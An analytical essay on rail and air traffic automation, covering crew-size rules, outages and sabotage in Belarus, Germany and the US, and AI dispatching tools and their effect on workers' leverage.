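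Europe is still testing how driverless trains respond to people near the track. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes Dutch trials of unattended stabling, the movement of trains in and out of the sidings where they wait between services. The equipment recognised buffer stops and other trains, and stopped the train at least 15 metres from them. It slowed the train when people were close to a platform edge. At Amersfoort, it stopped the train for a person in or very near the track area, but only slowed it for someone slightly further away. When the equipment developed a fault, the train braked and could not move again until the fault had been dealt with.

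That behaviour is sensible for a train moving slowly into a siding. A heavy freight train at full speed would have to detect a person from much further away, and if it slowed for everyone standing near the line, it would delay the trains behind it. Somebody would also have to reach the train after every fault. On a shared network, a stranded freight train delays other companies' passengers, so the operator would need recovery drivers near every busy line or an agreement to borrow another company's.

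AutoHaul is much easier to sell to other private mining railways. The Mining and Energy Union says Rio Tinto is already licensing it to other mine operators.

### America's two-person rule

In the United States, the law is a further obstacle. In April 2024 the FRA issued a rule that requires "at least two crewmembers on board", in the words of a federal appeals court (Eleventh Circuit, 2026), unless a one-person crew would be at least as safe. Some railways that already ran trains with one person may continue, and others can apply for special approval. A train with one person must have an alerter, a device that checks that the driver is still responding. The exceptions still require one person on board, so a driverless main-line train would presumably need a waiver or a new rule.

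The agency had previously taken the opposite position. It proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, then withdrew the proposal and tried to stop states from imposing their own minimums. Another appeals court threw out the withdrawal because the agency had not followed its usual procedures or fully explained why it changed its position, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*.

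Railway associations and several companies challenged the 2024 rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The Trump administration had defended the rule, although it dated from Joe Biden's presidency. The drivers' union, BLET, gave the administration full credit and called the decision an important victory for safety.

The judges were deciding whether the FRA had acted lawfully, not whether two people are safer than one. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person trains have been running safely and that no substantial data show a need for a second person. Settling this would require comparing accident rates for one- and two-person crews on similar trains and lines, which is not easy because the big American railways have rarely used one-person crews.

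BHP's runaway shows how a second person could help. When a driver has to climb down to deal with a stopped train, a colleague can stay in the cab and apply the brakes if the train starts to move. But one accident can't show how often this would matter, and better brakes might achieve the same. AutoHaul's 11 million kilometres don't show whether American freight trains need a second person either, since hardly any American line is as empty as the Pilbara.

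The evidence about jobs is clearer. The railways complained that the FRA had ignored the labour cost of keeping two-person crews. They said they would have switched to one-person crews without the rule. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court gave little weight to the predicted cost, partly because the agency might approve some one-person trains. Still, the railways had in effect admitted that they planned to remove a great many conductors, the second members of the crew. The conductors' union, SMART-TD (2025), sent a lawyer to court to defend the rule, which it described as a matter of members' safety.

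The rule also preserves the unions' leverage, whatever its effect on safety. Drivers and conductors largely belong to different unions, and either union can stop a railway that needs both on every train. With one-person crews, the conductors' union would lose that power, and a company facing a drivers' strike would need half as many substitutes.

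## When central control fails: Belarus, Germany and US aviation

A railway that moves its staff into a few control rooms depends on the cables and computers that link those rooms to the trains. These can fail or come under attack. Hackers and saboteurs disrupted the Belarusian railway in 2022, northern Germany lost its railway radio later that year, and a network fault grounded American aviation in November 2026. How quickly traffic recovered depended a good deal on who was still available to move it by other means.

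### Belarus before and after the invasion

In January 2022 Russia was sending troops into Belarus by rail for what it called exercises. On the 24th the Cyber-Partisans, a group of hackers opposed to President Alexander Lukashenko, announced that they had disabled much of the state railway's computer network. They offered to restore it if the government freed 50 political prisoners who needed medical care and the Russian troops left. They said they had spared the signalling and safety systems to avoid causing accidents.

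The railway confirmed only that its website and electronic ticketing were down, and told passengers to use the ticket offices. The hackers had hoped to slow freight traffic, including Russian military trains. Any delay was small, since the troops kept arriving, and a month later Russia invaded Ukraine partly from Belarus. The government met neither of the hackers' demands.

On 27 February, three days after the invasion, the group claimed a second attack, which it said had forced the railway into manual working and stopped trains around Minsk, Orsha and Osipovichi. An exiled railwayman with contacts among the staff agreed that traffic had suffered. But he was also an opponent of the government, and there seem to be no published traffic records to check this against.

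The physical damage is better established. From late February, small groups wrecked trackside signalling equipment to delay Russian military trains. Some of the saboteurs were railway workers or had help from them, and an organisation of former police and security officers encouraged the campaign. In April the interior ministry reported more than 80 acts of sabotage on the railway. The government wanted to look in control, so it had little reason to invent attacks, though it may have counted trivial incidents to justify terrorism charges.

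It is harder to say how much this delayed the army. The organisers claimed that traffic in the south almost stopped for a time and that trains then ran at only 15 to 20 kilometres an hour. On 19 March the head of Ukraine's railways thanked Belarusian railway workers and said that no trains were running between the two countries, but gave no details. The sabotage probably worsened supply problems for the Russian column outside Kyiv, and some accounts credit the saboteurs with stalling it. But the column was already across the border, on roads and under attack by Ukrainian troops, so it would have been in trouble even if the railway had worked perfectly.

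### Moving trains by telephone

Belarus could keep trains moving without its signals because, like other former Soviet railways, it still had duty officers at many stations. The fallback they use is close to the train orders of the 1920s:

1. The duty officer at one station telephones the next and asks whether the line between them is clear.
2. The second officer checks that the last train has arrived complete, and agrees to accept another.
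3. Staff set the points, by hand if the motors don't work, and secure them.
4. The first officer gives the driver a written permit to go as far as the next station.
5. Nobody sends another train until the second officer reports that this one has arrived.

The delay comes mostly from the last step. Suppose two stations are 12 kilometres apart and trains normally run at 60 kilometres an hour. With working signals, trains can follow one another perhaps ten minutes apart, or six an hour. When staff control the line by telephone, only one train can be between the stations at a time. Each train takes 12 minutes and the staff need perhaps five more for the calls and the permit, so the line can carry between three and four trains an hour. If drivers must also keep to 20 kilometres an hour, it can carry about one and a half.

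One train every 40 minutes would ruin a commuter service, but an army can do a lot with it. The saboteurs could slow the Russian trains, but they could not close the line for long without repeated sabotage.

Manual working also changed whose cooperation the army needed. With stations 12 kilometres apart, a train travelling 300 kilometres by telephone needs about 25 duty officers to accept it and pass it on, and any of them could delay it by taking a long time to answer the phone. Railway workers had roughly this power in 1917, and sabotage had given some of it back to them.

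They don't seem to have made much open use of it. There was no general strike on the railway, and quiet delays would have left little trace. In 1917 the railwaymen who blocked Kornilov's trains had the government's support, whereas in Belarus the government was hunting them. Security forces detained dozens of railway workers, some apparently for little more than following a banned channel where staff shared information. Patrols guarded the lines, and police shot and wounded some suspected saboteurs while arresting them.

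In December 2022 a court in Gomel sentenced three men from Svetlahorsk to between 21 and 23 years in prison for an attack on signalling equipment. In February 2023 a court in Mogilev sentenced two others to 22 years each. Nobody had died in these attacks. Belarus had meanwhile extended the death penalty to attempted terrorism. A duty officer thinking of letting the phone ring must have known all this. Each station has only one duty officer per shift, so it would have been easy to work out who was responsible for the delay.

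### Germany without its radio

Early on Saturday 8 October 2022, Deutsche Bahn, the state railway, lost its digital train radio in northern Germany. Long-distance and regional trains in Lower Saxony, Schleswig-Holstein, Hamburg and Bremen stopped for about three hours as a result, and delays and cancellations continued after the radio came back. Damage to cables had disabled both the normal connection and its backup. The transport minister, Volker Wissing, called the damage targeted and deliberate.

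The drivers had turned up for work, and the track, points and signals were sound. In principle, drivers could have kept going on green signals. But signals keep trains apart only if everything they rely on is in order, and railways use the radio when something goes wrong. The signals might not detect a car on a crossing or a tree on the track, but a signaller who learns of the car, or a driver who sees the tree from the next track, can send an emergency call telling every driver in the area to stop.

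In February 2016 a signaller at Bad Aibling in Bavaria overrode the normal protection and let two trains onto the same single track. He realised his mistake and tried to send an emergency call, but he selected the wrong kind and it did not reach the drivers. The trains collided and twelve people died. With the radio out across a whole region, no signaller could have reached drivers with an emergency call after a mistake.

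The radio also replaced people. German signallers use it to dictate written orders to drivers, such as permission to pass a failed signal. Station staff used to deliver these orders on paper, and could stop a train with a flag or lamp. Once railways could speak to drivers directly, they no longer needed someone at every station for this, just as radio eliminated the last American telegraphers' jobs. So when the radio fails, far fewer people are available to take over its work. Signallers can call individual drivers on ordinary mobile phones, but they can't ring thirty at once and may not have their numbers.

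Lines with in-cab signalling, such as Rio Tinto's, depend on the radio even more, because a train cannot get permission to move without it.

Recovery in Germany therefore depended on restoring the radio, which took technicians about three hours. Deutsche Bahn could not have sent staff to hundreds of stations that quickly. Afterwards the federal police patrolled the lines more heavily, and Deutsche Bahn and the government promised more guards, more cameras and additional backup for important communications links. The additional backup is probably the most useful of these measures. Germany has over 33,000 kilometres of railway, too much for guards to watch, but a communications network with more independent routes can lose one or two without passengers noticing.

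### The American ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November 2026, the FAA had a technical problem that began with an attempt to improve the network. It ordered a nationwide ground stop "out of an abundance of caution", according to its official account, *Nationwide Ground Stop*. A ground stop holds aircraft before take-off. Most apply to one airport or region, but this one covered the whole of the US and lasted until 8:15 p.m.

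It was the longest nationwide stop in 25 years, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages that week, but the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest failures were linked or caused maliciously.

Hanson (2026) reports the FAA's findings in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Seventeen of the agency's 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, became unstable. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed ageing equipment on the network that carries radar data and controllers' communications. Early findings traced the attempts to two remote sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas. The network stabilised after L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked both sites.

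The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install a new device at the Arkansas site on 21 October, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Bedford said the technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the new fibre-optic line had a fault, and forced the change through. This set off a "firestorm" of signals on the old copper line kept as a backup.

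The companies involved give different accounts. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the move from copper to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer of the new device, replies that the device worked as configured and wasn't a router, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Each company puts most of the blame on others, and Bedford also has a reason to stress the age of the network, since the administration is asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. Old equipment clearly let the trouble spread, but replacing it means thousands more jobs like the one in Arkansas. Unless the FAA can stop a mistake at one site from affecting others, the modernisation will itself be risky for some years.

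Similar accidents have happened before. Hanson mentions a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris. In January 2023, contract workers deleted critical files from the system that warns pilots of hazards, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide.

### Controllers without reliable radar

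Unlike the German trains, aircraft in flight could not stop where they were. About 3,500 were airborne, according to Sunny K S's *Why the FAA Ordered the Biggest US Ground Stop Since 9/11* (2026). Controllers kept handling them with inconsistent radar and communications data, while the ground stop prevented nearly all new traffic from joining them. By 7:05 p.m. the aviation data firm Cirium had counted 827 diversions, 670 of them returns to the departure airport. The FAA said it had accounted for every flight.

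This was a kind of fallback working. Controllers can keep aircraft apart with less information if there are fewer of them and the gaps are larger. The FAA got through the 1981 strike the same way, although then the equipment worked and most of the controllers were missing. Airlines cancelled about 7,000 flights on the first day of that strike. On 13 November 2026, the tracking service FlightAware counted 9,201 cancellations. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because there is more traffic now and FlightAware's figure includes foreign flights to and from the United States. Even so, a botched installation at one site disrupted that day's flights about as badly as the walkout did on its first day, though the strike's effects lasted far longer.

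The network technicians mattered most that afternoon. The FAA could order a national halt within minutes, but it could not lift the halt until staff at its contractor, L3Harris, had found the source of the flood. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained that the company was too slow to find it. When maintenance staff stay away from a railway, by contrast, it usually takes days before train service is affected.

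### Why the restart took days

Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, gives FlightAware's figures for the three days:

| Day | Flights cancelled |
|---|---|
| Friday 13 November | 9,201 |
| Saturday 14 November | 6,698 |
| Sunday 15 November, by evening | At least 1,956 |

Nearly half of the cancellations therefore came after the ground stop had ended. The FAA's count is lower, at about 12,462, and the agency notes that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. On either count, airlines took far longer to recover than the network did.

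An aircraft usually flies several legs a day, so one that spent Friday evening in Denver could not make Saturday's first flight from Boston. Crews were also in the wrong places. Ground staff, whose shifts were planned around the timetable, had to refuel, clean and load aircraft that arrived in no particular order. Javier Vidal, who runs the company Moonware, told Lin that these workers often couldn't tell what a given aircraft still needed, because much of the coordination runs on radios, spreadsheets and paper. Vidal sells software meant to replace those methods, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. He also leaves out that radios and paper kept working on the day a national data network failed.

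For those few days, baggage handlers and dispatchers at each airport had more influence than usual over which flights left. Refusing overtime would have hurt an airline much more that weekend than in an ordinary week. An employer recovering from a central failure needs local staff to do extra work and improvise, and it can't easily force them to do either.

### Stopping without steering

In all three countries, a handful of people or a single fault stopped or slowed traffic over an enormous area, but none of those people could send a train or an aircraft anywhere. The Cyber-Partisans could shut down the ticket system but couldn't turn round a troop train, so they had to ask the government to send the Russians home. Whoever cut off the German radio could not have moved a carriage from Hamburg to Bremen. The technician in Arkansas accidentally halted departures across the whole country while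 trying to install a new device.

The FAA came closest to choosing which traffic moved. It let medical evacuations and flights carrying life-saving medicines continue while nearly all other flights waited. It could do this because controllers, pilots and airlines accept its orders, and because part of the system still worked. A saboteur who breaks a control centre has neither advantage, though someone who seizes a working one might have the second.

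How long a stoppage lasts then depends on whether anyone is left to work by hand, and on many lines there are few such people:

| System | Who could move traffic if central control failed |
|---|---|
| Belarusian main lines | Duty officers at many stations, by telephone and written permit |
| American CTC line | Train crews, who can work the points by hand but need someone to authorise each movement |
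| British line run from an operating centre | Mobile staff, if enough of them know the line and can reach it |
| Paris metro, Line 1 | About a dozen posts of mobile staff, enough to rescue a few trains |
| Rio Tinto's ore railway | Drivers in distant hubs, probably too few to run the whole network |

For the systems lower down the table, fallback working is only a way to clear up after the service stops, not a way to run a slower one. Line 1's mobile staff can get passengers out of stuck trains, but there are far too few of them to drive a normal service. If the line's control system failed for a week, RATP would presumably have to close the line and run buses. Île-de-France could cope with that, but a mining company whose trains had all stopped in the desert would have fewer options.

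The loss of duty officers and signallers affects workers' leverage in two ways. An employer or government no longer faces the risk that they will refuse to pass a train, but it also can't call on them when the central system fails. It therefore depends more on the few technicians who can repair that system. In Belarus the authorities could fall back on thousands of frightened railway staff. A government with a fully automated railway would have to rely on a much smaller group, perhaps working for a contractor. Threatening them would do little to speed up the repair, because officials wouldn't know whether it really needed three hours or three days.

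## What AI dispatch does now and which jobs it may take next

Trains run late every day, and dispatchers spend much of their time deciding which ones should wait. AI dispatch is software that predicts conflicts between trains and proposes or carries out changes to their order, route or timing. Railways want it mainly because their lines are full and experienced dispatchers are scarce. It also affects dispatchers' leverage, because a railway with good software may need fewer of them and could more easily replace a striking dispatcher with an inexperienced manager.

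### One late train on a single track

Suppose a single-track section joins two stretches of double track. An express is scheduled to enter it from the west at 8:00 and takes 8 minutes to cross. A freight train is scheduled to enter from the east at 8:10 and takes 20 minutes. Switching the route from one train to the other takes two minutes. Today the express is 12 minutes late, so the freight train reaches the section first.

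| Order | Express enters | Freight enters | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight first | 8:32, 32 minutes late | 8:10, on time | 32 minutes |
| Express first | 8:12, 12 minutes late | 8:22, 12 minutes late | 24 minutes |

The dispatcher should hold the freight train, although it is on time and the line is free. If the express were 20 minutes late, holding the freight train would cause 40 minutes of delay in total, while sending it first would still cause 32. Sending the freight train first becomes the better choice once the express is more than 16 minutes late, so the dispatcher needs a good estimate of when the express will arrive. In these totals, a minute's delay to a load of gravel also counts the same as a minute's delay to 400 commuters, so somebody has to decide how much each train matters.

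Two trains can cross a junction in two orders, three in six, and ten in about 3.6 million. Each choice also changes when the trains reach the next junction. Unite!, a European university alliance with a research project on dispatching, describes this as a tree of effects that grows rapidly the deeper one looks. Most of the possible combinations are obviously bad, and an experienced dispatcher never considers them. That experience is a large part of why dispatchers are hard to replace.

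### Fixed rules, optimization and learning

British railways have used the simplest method, automatic route setting, since the 1980s. As a train approaches a junction, the software looks up the train in the timetable and requests the right route from the interlocking. If two trains need the same junction, it applies rules that engineers wrote in advance. The signaller watches and can take over. *Rescheduling Railway Traffic on Real Time Situations using Time-Interval Variables* (Cappart and Schaus, 2017) describes the usual division of labour, in which software directs trains according to the timetable and an operator has very little time to decide by hand what to do after a disturbance. If the operator walked out, trains could in principle keep running until something unexpected happened, which would be soon on a busy line.

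Mathematical optimization searches for the best plan instead of following rules. Programmers write the track layout, running times and safety constraints as equations and inequalities, and a solver looks for the plan with the least delay. As it searches, it keeps track of the best plan found so far and a proven lower limit on the delay of any plan. If the best plan so far has 110 minutes of delay and the limit is 100, a better plan could save at most ten minutes. But the search can take far too long when there are many trains.

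In reinforcement learning, software repeatedly controls simulated trains. It receives a reward when they arrive and a penalty when they block each other, and gradually adjusts its behaviour. Training is slow, but the finished model can decide quickly.

The Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) helped build a simulator called Flatland so that researchers could compare these methods. It represents a railway as a grid. At every step each train can go forward, turn, stop or carry on as before, and trains sometimes break down. Trains can't reverse, so two that meet head-on are stuck for the rest of the run and may trap others behind them.

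*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which teams had eight hours to solve as many increasingly difficult problems as they could. The winners used optimization and brought 98.6% of their trains to their destinations. Their program planned one train at a time in order of priority, then repeatedly replanned groups of trains to see if the total travel time fell. The best-ranked reinforcement learning team brought 78.5% of its trains to their destinations. The second-ranked reinforcement learning team reached 88.1%, but it attempted about a third fewer problems and so avoided many of the hardest.

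Learning methods have improved since then. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one model to decide when each train should set out and another to route it. With 80 trains on a small map, about half arrived and, on average, no more than four got stuck. The models did better than the 2020 winners' planning method, which coped badly with such crowding. The test was deliberately harsh, so the result isn't comparable with the 98.6% of 2020. Still, no railway would hand over to a dispatcher that got only half the trains to their destinations. The study also assumes there are enough staff and rolling stock, which a dispatcher can't assume during a strike.

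Deutsche Bahn has tested machine learning on a more realistic simulation of the lines around Magdeburg. In Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Building the Traffic Management of the Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a system combining machine learning with conventional methods had to reroute 20 to 35 trains after a sudden closure. It beat conventional optimization in six of seven scenarios and took 10 to 20 seconds. A later version handled up to 41 trains in under 30 seconds with a 94% success rate, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025).

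The later article adds that classical methods need more than an hour for 35 trains. That time must depend on how detailed the model is and how close to perfect the answer has to be, since the Austrian railway ÖBB has solved conflicts among up to 79 trains in under ten seconds with search methods much like those of the 2020 winners. So speed is probably no longer the main obstacle. Reliability is a bigger one, because a system that fails 6% of the time still needs a dispatcher who can step in.

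Learned models and optimizers also work well together. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (Haque, Sehmisch and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a learned model narrows down the possible platforms and routes at a disrupted station before an optimizer chooses among them. The program can restore options if the model has ruled out too many. Within 60 seconds, it matched or beat a recent rival method in more than 80% of cases.

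### Deutsche Bahn's assistant

The best-documented tool in daily use belongs to DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that runs most of Germany's track and signals. The company's eight control centres handle about 45,000 trains a day, according to a presentation by Hebbe (2024). On German railways, a dispatcher watches a long corridor and decides which train should go first, while signallers, each with a smaller area, set the routes and are responsible for safety. The dispatcher and signallers mostly settle changes by telephone.

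DB InfraGO began testing its assistant, ADA-PMB, on the Berlin S-Bahn (suburban railway) in 2020, and on a line with express, local and freight trains in 2022. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO’s Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, explain how it works:

1. It takes a snapshot of the track, the timetable, the trains' positions and the routes already set.
2. It works out which routes and speeds are possible for each train, and which of them conflict.
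3. It gathers hints about where a good plan might lie. Many come from the previous plan, since traffic changes little between runs. For trains where that plan is no help, a machine-learning model suggests a speed.
4. An optimizer searches for the plan with the least delay at passenger stops, allowing for the trains' priorities. It has 60 seconds, and the tool uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible.
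5. The tool checks the plan against what has happened in the meantime and turns it into advice, such as letting one train overtake another.

Zieger and Richta considered relying on machine learning alone but decided against it because it is hard to explain why such a system chose a particular answer. Competition law requires DB InfraGO to treat competing train companies equally, and a company whose train has to wait may want to know why. The Federal Network Agency is legally responsible for checking that the tool is neutral, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*.

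Around Frankfurt, dispatchers followed 7,183 of the tool's 10,231 suggestions about merging trains, or about 70%. Richta (2025) estimates that following a suggestion improved a train's punctuality by 100 seconds on average. Dispatchers chose which suggestions to follow, so this was not a controlled trial. They may have rejected suggestions in the most difficult situations, which would make this estimate too high. The effect varied widely between places and was weak at Frankfurt's main station.

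Deutsche Bahn has a separate AI tool for S-Bahn networks. Pitane Blue (2023) reports that the tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main area in 2022, or about 159 minutes a day. Munich's central S-Bahn line alone carries about 900 trains a day, so even if all the savings had been on that line, they would have averaged less than 11 seconds per train.

ADA-PMB only gives advice, which both the dispatcher and the signaller can accept or reject. In the pilots, the advice appears in a separate window, and a dispatcher who wants to follow it has to find the trains on another screen and phone the signaller. Zieger and Richta admit that advice therefore gets lost when the dispatcher is busiest. DB InfraGO plans to build the tool into dispatchers' workstations and replace the phone calls with digital messages by the end of 2027.

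So far this has taken little leverage away from anyone. Trains would run only a little later if dispatchers ignored the tool, whereas none would run in the signallers' areas if the signallers stayed at home. But since 2025 the tool's advice has gone directly to signallers on parts of the line from Munich to Lindau that no dispatcher monitors. A signaller with good advice can do some of a dispatcher's work, and a manager standing in for either could presumably use the advice too.

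A bigger change would be what DB InfraGO calls an autopilot for signal boxes. Signallers now enter new routes by hand when plans change. The autopilot would turn a dispatching decision into a route, check that the train may use that line, and send the instruction to the interlocking. A preliminary study found this feasible, and DB InfraGO expects that each signaller could then cover a larger area. The company wants this partly because trains can't run through an area when its signaller is off sick or the post is vacant. The same system would also help the company keep trains running during a strike.

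### Advice, approval and action

AI4REALNET, a European research project whose partners include SBB and Deutsche Bahn, distinguishes three levels of automation: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official progress report, published by CORDIS, covers railways, power grids and air traffic control. The project has drawn up 62 performance measures, including operators' trust and workload, and tests its methods in simulators.

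For workers' leverage, it matters more what happens if the dispatcher does nothing. Researchers and manufacturers showed several answers at Borlänge in Sweden on 27 May 2026, where they presented 26 demonstrations. The posters in Europe's Rail's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026) include these:

| Type | Demonstration | If the dispatcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Siemens software makes a new two-hour plan within 20 seconds | The old plan stays in force |
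| Action with approval | One language model proposes a solution and another criticises it (ENYSE, Spain) | The old plan stays in force |
| Action unless stopped | The screen shows a conflict and a countdown (ÖBB, Austria) | The software carries out its own solution |
| Action without approval | The software finds and resolves conflicts by itself (Mermec, Italy) | The software carries out its own solution |

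Only the Spanish system gives dispatchers leverage, though the two screens might look much alike and a dispatcher might click on both all day. If the dispatcher goes home, a railway using the Spanish system can't change its plans, while under the Austrian system the countdown runs out and the trains carry on.

Most of these systems are still some way from controlling real trains. The Austrian and Spanish tests were simulations. The Italian system also has a semi-automatic mode, which expert operators from Italy's state-owned rail network tried and found intuitive. An Estonian demonstration used automatic control only while there were many conflicts, then returned control to the dispatcher, who could draw on experience for a wider range of solutions.

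The most impressive figure comes from a French simulation of Saint-Lazare station in Paris, which has 27 platforms and about 100 trains an hour. Optimization cut delays there and at another complex site by 50% to 60% on average. But the baseline was sticking to the original plan, which no competent dispatcher would do. The gain over experienced dispatchers would probably be smaller.

In one test with real trains, a traffic controller used software that combines deep learning with optimization to adjust where trains pass each other on a single-track line in southern Sweden. The researchers say the software spares controllers tiresome minor updates and that handling its proposals could be automated.

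Automation doesn't always reduce the workload of control room staff. In a Swedish simulation, four dispatchers performed better and found part of their job less demanding with a new support tool, though this is a very small sample. In a Dutch simulation with 28 operators, linking traffic control to self-driving trains increased the controllers' workload, because their procedures didn't fit the new system and the software gave them too little help. The Dutch result is a good reason to doubt that every new system will quickly reduce the number of control room jobs.

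According to Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026), several projects explored how automation could support railway staff rather than replace them. In its poster, ÖBB says it wants dispatchers to move "from active control to passive supervision" and to manage larger networks. Larger areas mean fewer posts, even if nobody loses a job. Like Rio Tinto's remaining drivers in Western Australia, dispatchers who mostly watch will also get less practice at taking over.

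### Britain, North America and China

Britain's rail industry published its first joint AI plan in April 2026, according to Network Rail's *Railway sets course for AI on journey to Great British Railways* (2026). One of its three priority projects would predict the knock-on effects of a disruption and suggest how to recover, while the other two concern fares and passengers' connections. Railway Supply's *Digital train traffic optimization system* reports that Avanti West Coast is trying out software that generates alternative train plans after staff enter the day's conditions. Both tools would advise controllers, but a signaller or automatic route setting would still have to carry out the plan. Belgium's Infrabel has run a similar pilot to advise its operational managers, according to a software vendor's blog, *AI Agents for Railway Control Rooms*.

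*Railroads ramp up the use of artificial intelligence* (Gunnoe, 2024) describes how Union Pacific, in the United States, uses AI to recommend operating plans and to replace them after a derailment or bad weather. The company also wants to study how staff run its freight terminals and turn the best methods into turn-by-turn directions, which would put workers' expertise into a system that the company owns. CSX is introducing new dispatching software from Siemens in a rollout due to last until 2027 (Railway News, *CSX & Siemens*, 2023). The software includes the traffic management product that Siemens used for its demonstration at Borlänge. Dispatchers still make the decisions, but CSX would already have part of the platform if it wanted to automate more of them.

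China has gone further in automating driving. Since the high-speed line from Beijing to Zhangjiakou opened at the end of 2019, its trains have driven themselves at up to 350 kilometres an hour, with a driver in the cab. It is less clear how much Chinese dispatchers rely on AI.

### Why the law keeps people in charge

Lefebvre-Renard, Lebe and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it, because safety standards are so strict. They work for the train manufacturer Alstom, which would like to sell more AI. They argue that to satisfy regulators, developers will have to define the conditions in which a system should work, show that it performs reliably in them, and explain its results in terms people understand.

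Dispatching software avoids much of this problem because its bad choices can make trains late, but the interlocking won't let it send two of them onto the same piece of track. This is probably why main lines have adopted AI for dispatching before driving.

The interlocking protects trains only while it is working. When a signal fails, the signaller has to find out whether the line is clear and give the driver permission to pass, and one mistake can be fatal. Before the 2016 collision at Bad Aibling, no equipment had failed, but the signaller mistakenly overrode the interlocking's protection. Software that took over this work would have to meet the strictest standards, so signallers will probably still handle emergencies long after software has taken over their routine work.

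Safety law does more to protect signallers' skills than the number of signallers employed. A British employer with competent, rested signallers may still give each of them a larger area if it can show that this is safe. The American two-person rule sets a staffing level, but only for the crew on the train.

### Which functions may go next

The last column of this table is a forecast for busy main lines in Europe and North America. The dates could easily be wrong by five years, and those towards the bottom are less certain.

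| Function | Position in late 2026 | Forecast: software does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection | Automatic on many lines | Already |
| Route setting | Automatic on many lines while trains follow the plan | About 2030, including changes of plan |
| Passenger information | Software answers routine questions | About 2030 |
| Maintenance planning | Software predicts some faults | About 2030 |
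| Rescheduling | Advice in daily use, automatic action in tests | Early 2030s |
| Crew and vehicle rostering | Software plans ahead, people make changes on the day | Early to mid-2030s |
| Remote train recovery | Trials in depots | Late 2030s |
| Physical repair | People, with some help from drones and robots | After 2040 |

Conflict detection is automated first because it is mostly arithmetic. Software can calculate from the trains' positions and planned speeds when two of them will need the same track. Before ADA-PMB, DB InfraGO's systems could already find conflicts, but dispatchers had to rely on their experience to resolve them.

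Route setting will change more. Automatic systems already follow the timetable, and the German autopilot would let them follow a revised plan too. Europe's Rail's *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (2025) defines the concept and lists possible uses in 168 pages. The main obstacle is old equipment. Computers can't easily operate mechanical lever frames, so the signallers who still use them could keep their jobs longer than those in the modern centres.

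Passenger information is easy to automate because a wrong answer rarely endangers anyone. Belgium's national train company used a chatbot that had about 30,000 conversations a month but answered only 65% of questions correctly. The new chatbot handles long or misspelt questions better and passes the hardest ones to staff, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian railway operator launches new AI chat bot*. Customer service staff may lose many jobs to such systems, but they could never have stopped the trains by striking.

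Maintenance planners have little immediate leverage either, because technicians could follow the existing schedule for some time if the planners stopped work. Cameras on South Eastern Railway's trains in Britain have picked up 41 cases of overheating equipment and prevented more than 9,000 minutes of delay, according to Network Rail's announcement of the AI plan. Europe's Rail has supported research into software that predicts faults and ranks the possible responses, taking account of risk and the disruption the work would cause.

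Dispatchers have the most to lose if rescheduling is automated. The algorithms are good enough to give useful advice, and most of the remaining work is connecting them to the signalling, checking their data and persuading regulators, which takes railways years however quickly AI improves. A railway would probably first let the algorithms act without a dispatcher's approval on a simple line, or at night, and keep dispatchers for serious disruption.

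Rostering comes later because a new plan for the trains also needs drivers and carriages in the right places. Software can already prepare rosters in advance, but ADA-PMB doesn't handle roster conflicts on the day, when two journeys need the same train or crew. Zieger and Richta list these conflicts among the problems it leaves out, partly because the data is unavailable. A plan that saves ten minutes on the track can still fail if the driver's shift is about to end. The staff who find another driver, often by ringing round and asking favours, can therefore delay a railway's recovery even if they don't control the signals.

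Somebody usually has to go to a stranded train to recover it. A project led by Deutsche Bahn, meant to help with a shortage of drivers, is fitting a high-speed train with remote control and AI obstacle detection for use in depots, and plans to finish testing it in 2028, according to Railway News' *Germany* (2025). On a main line, a remote driver could move a train whose computer had failed, but couldn't couple up 222 loose wagons in the desert. Remote driving also depends on a good radio connection, and a lost connection may be why the train stopped.

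Physical repair will probably remain a human job the longest. Bahn Fachverlag's *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* shows an AI-assisted robot that Deutsche Bahn has in Munich to inspect the undersides of trains. Infrabel sends out drones from its national control centre in Brussels and is training about thirty pilots. The drones do preparatory tasks so that repair teams can start the main work sooner, but they can't fly in bad weather, when equipment is especially likely to break. Infrabel calls them a tool and not a replacement for people, according to Railvolution's *Infrabel deploys drones to improve train traffic flow*.

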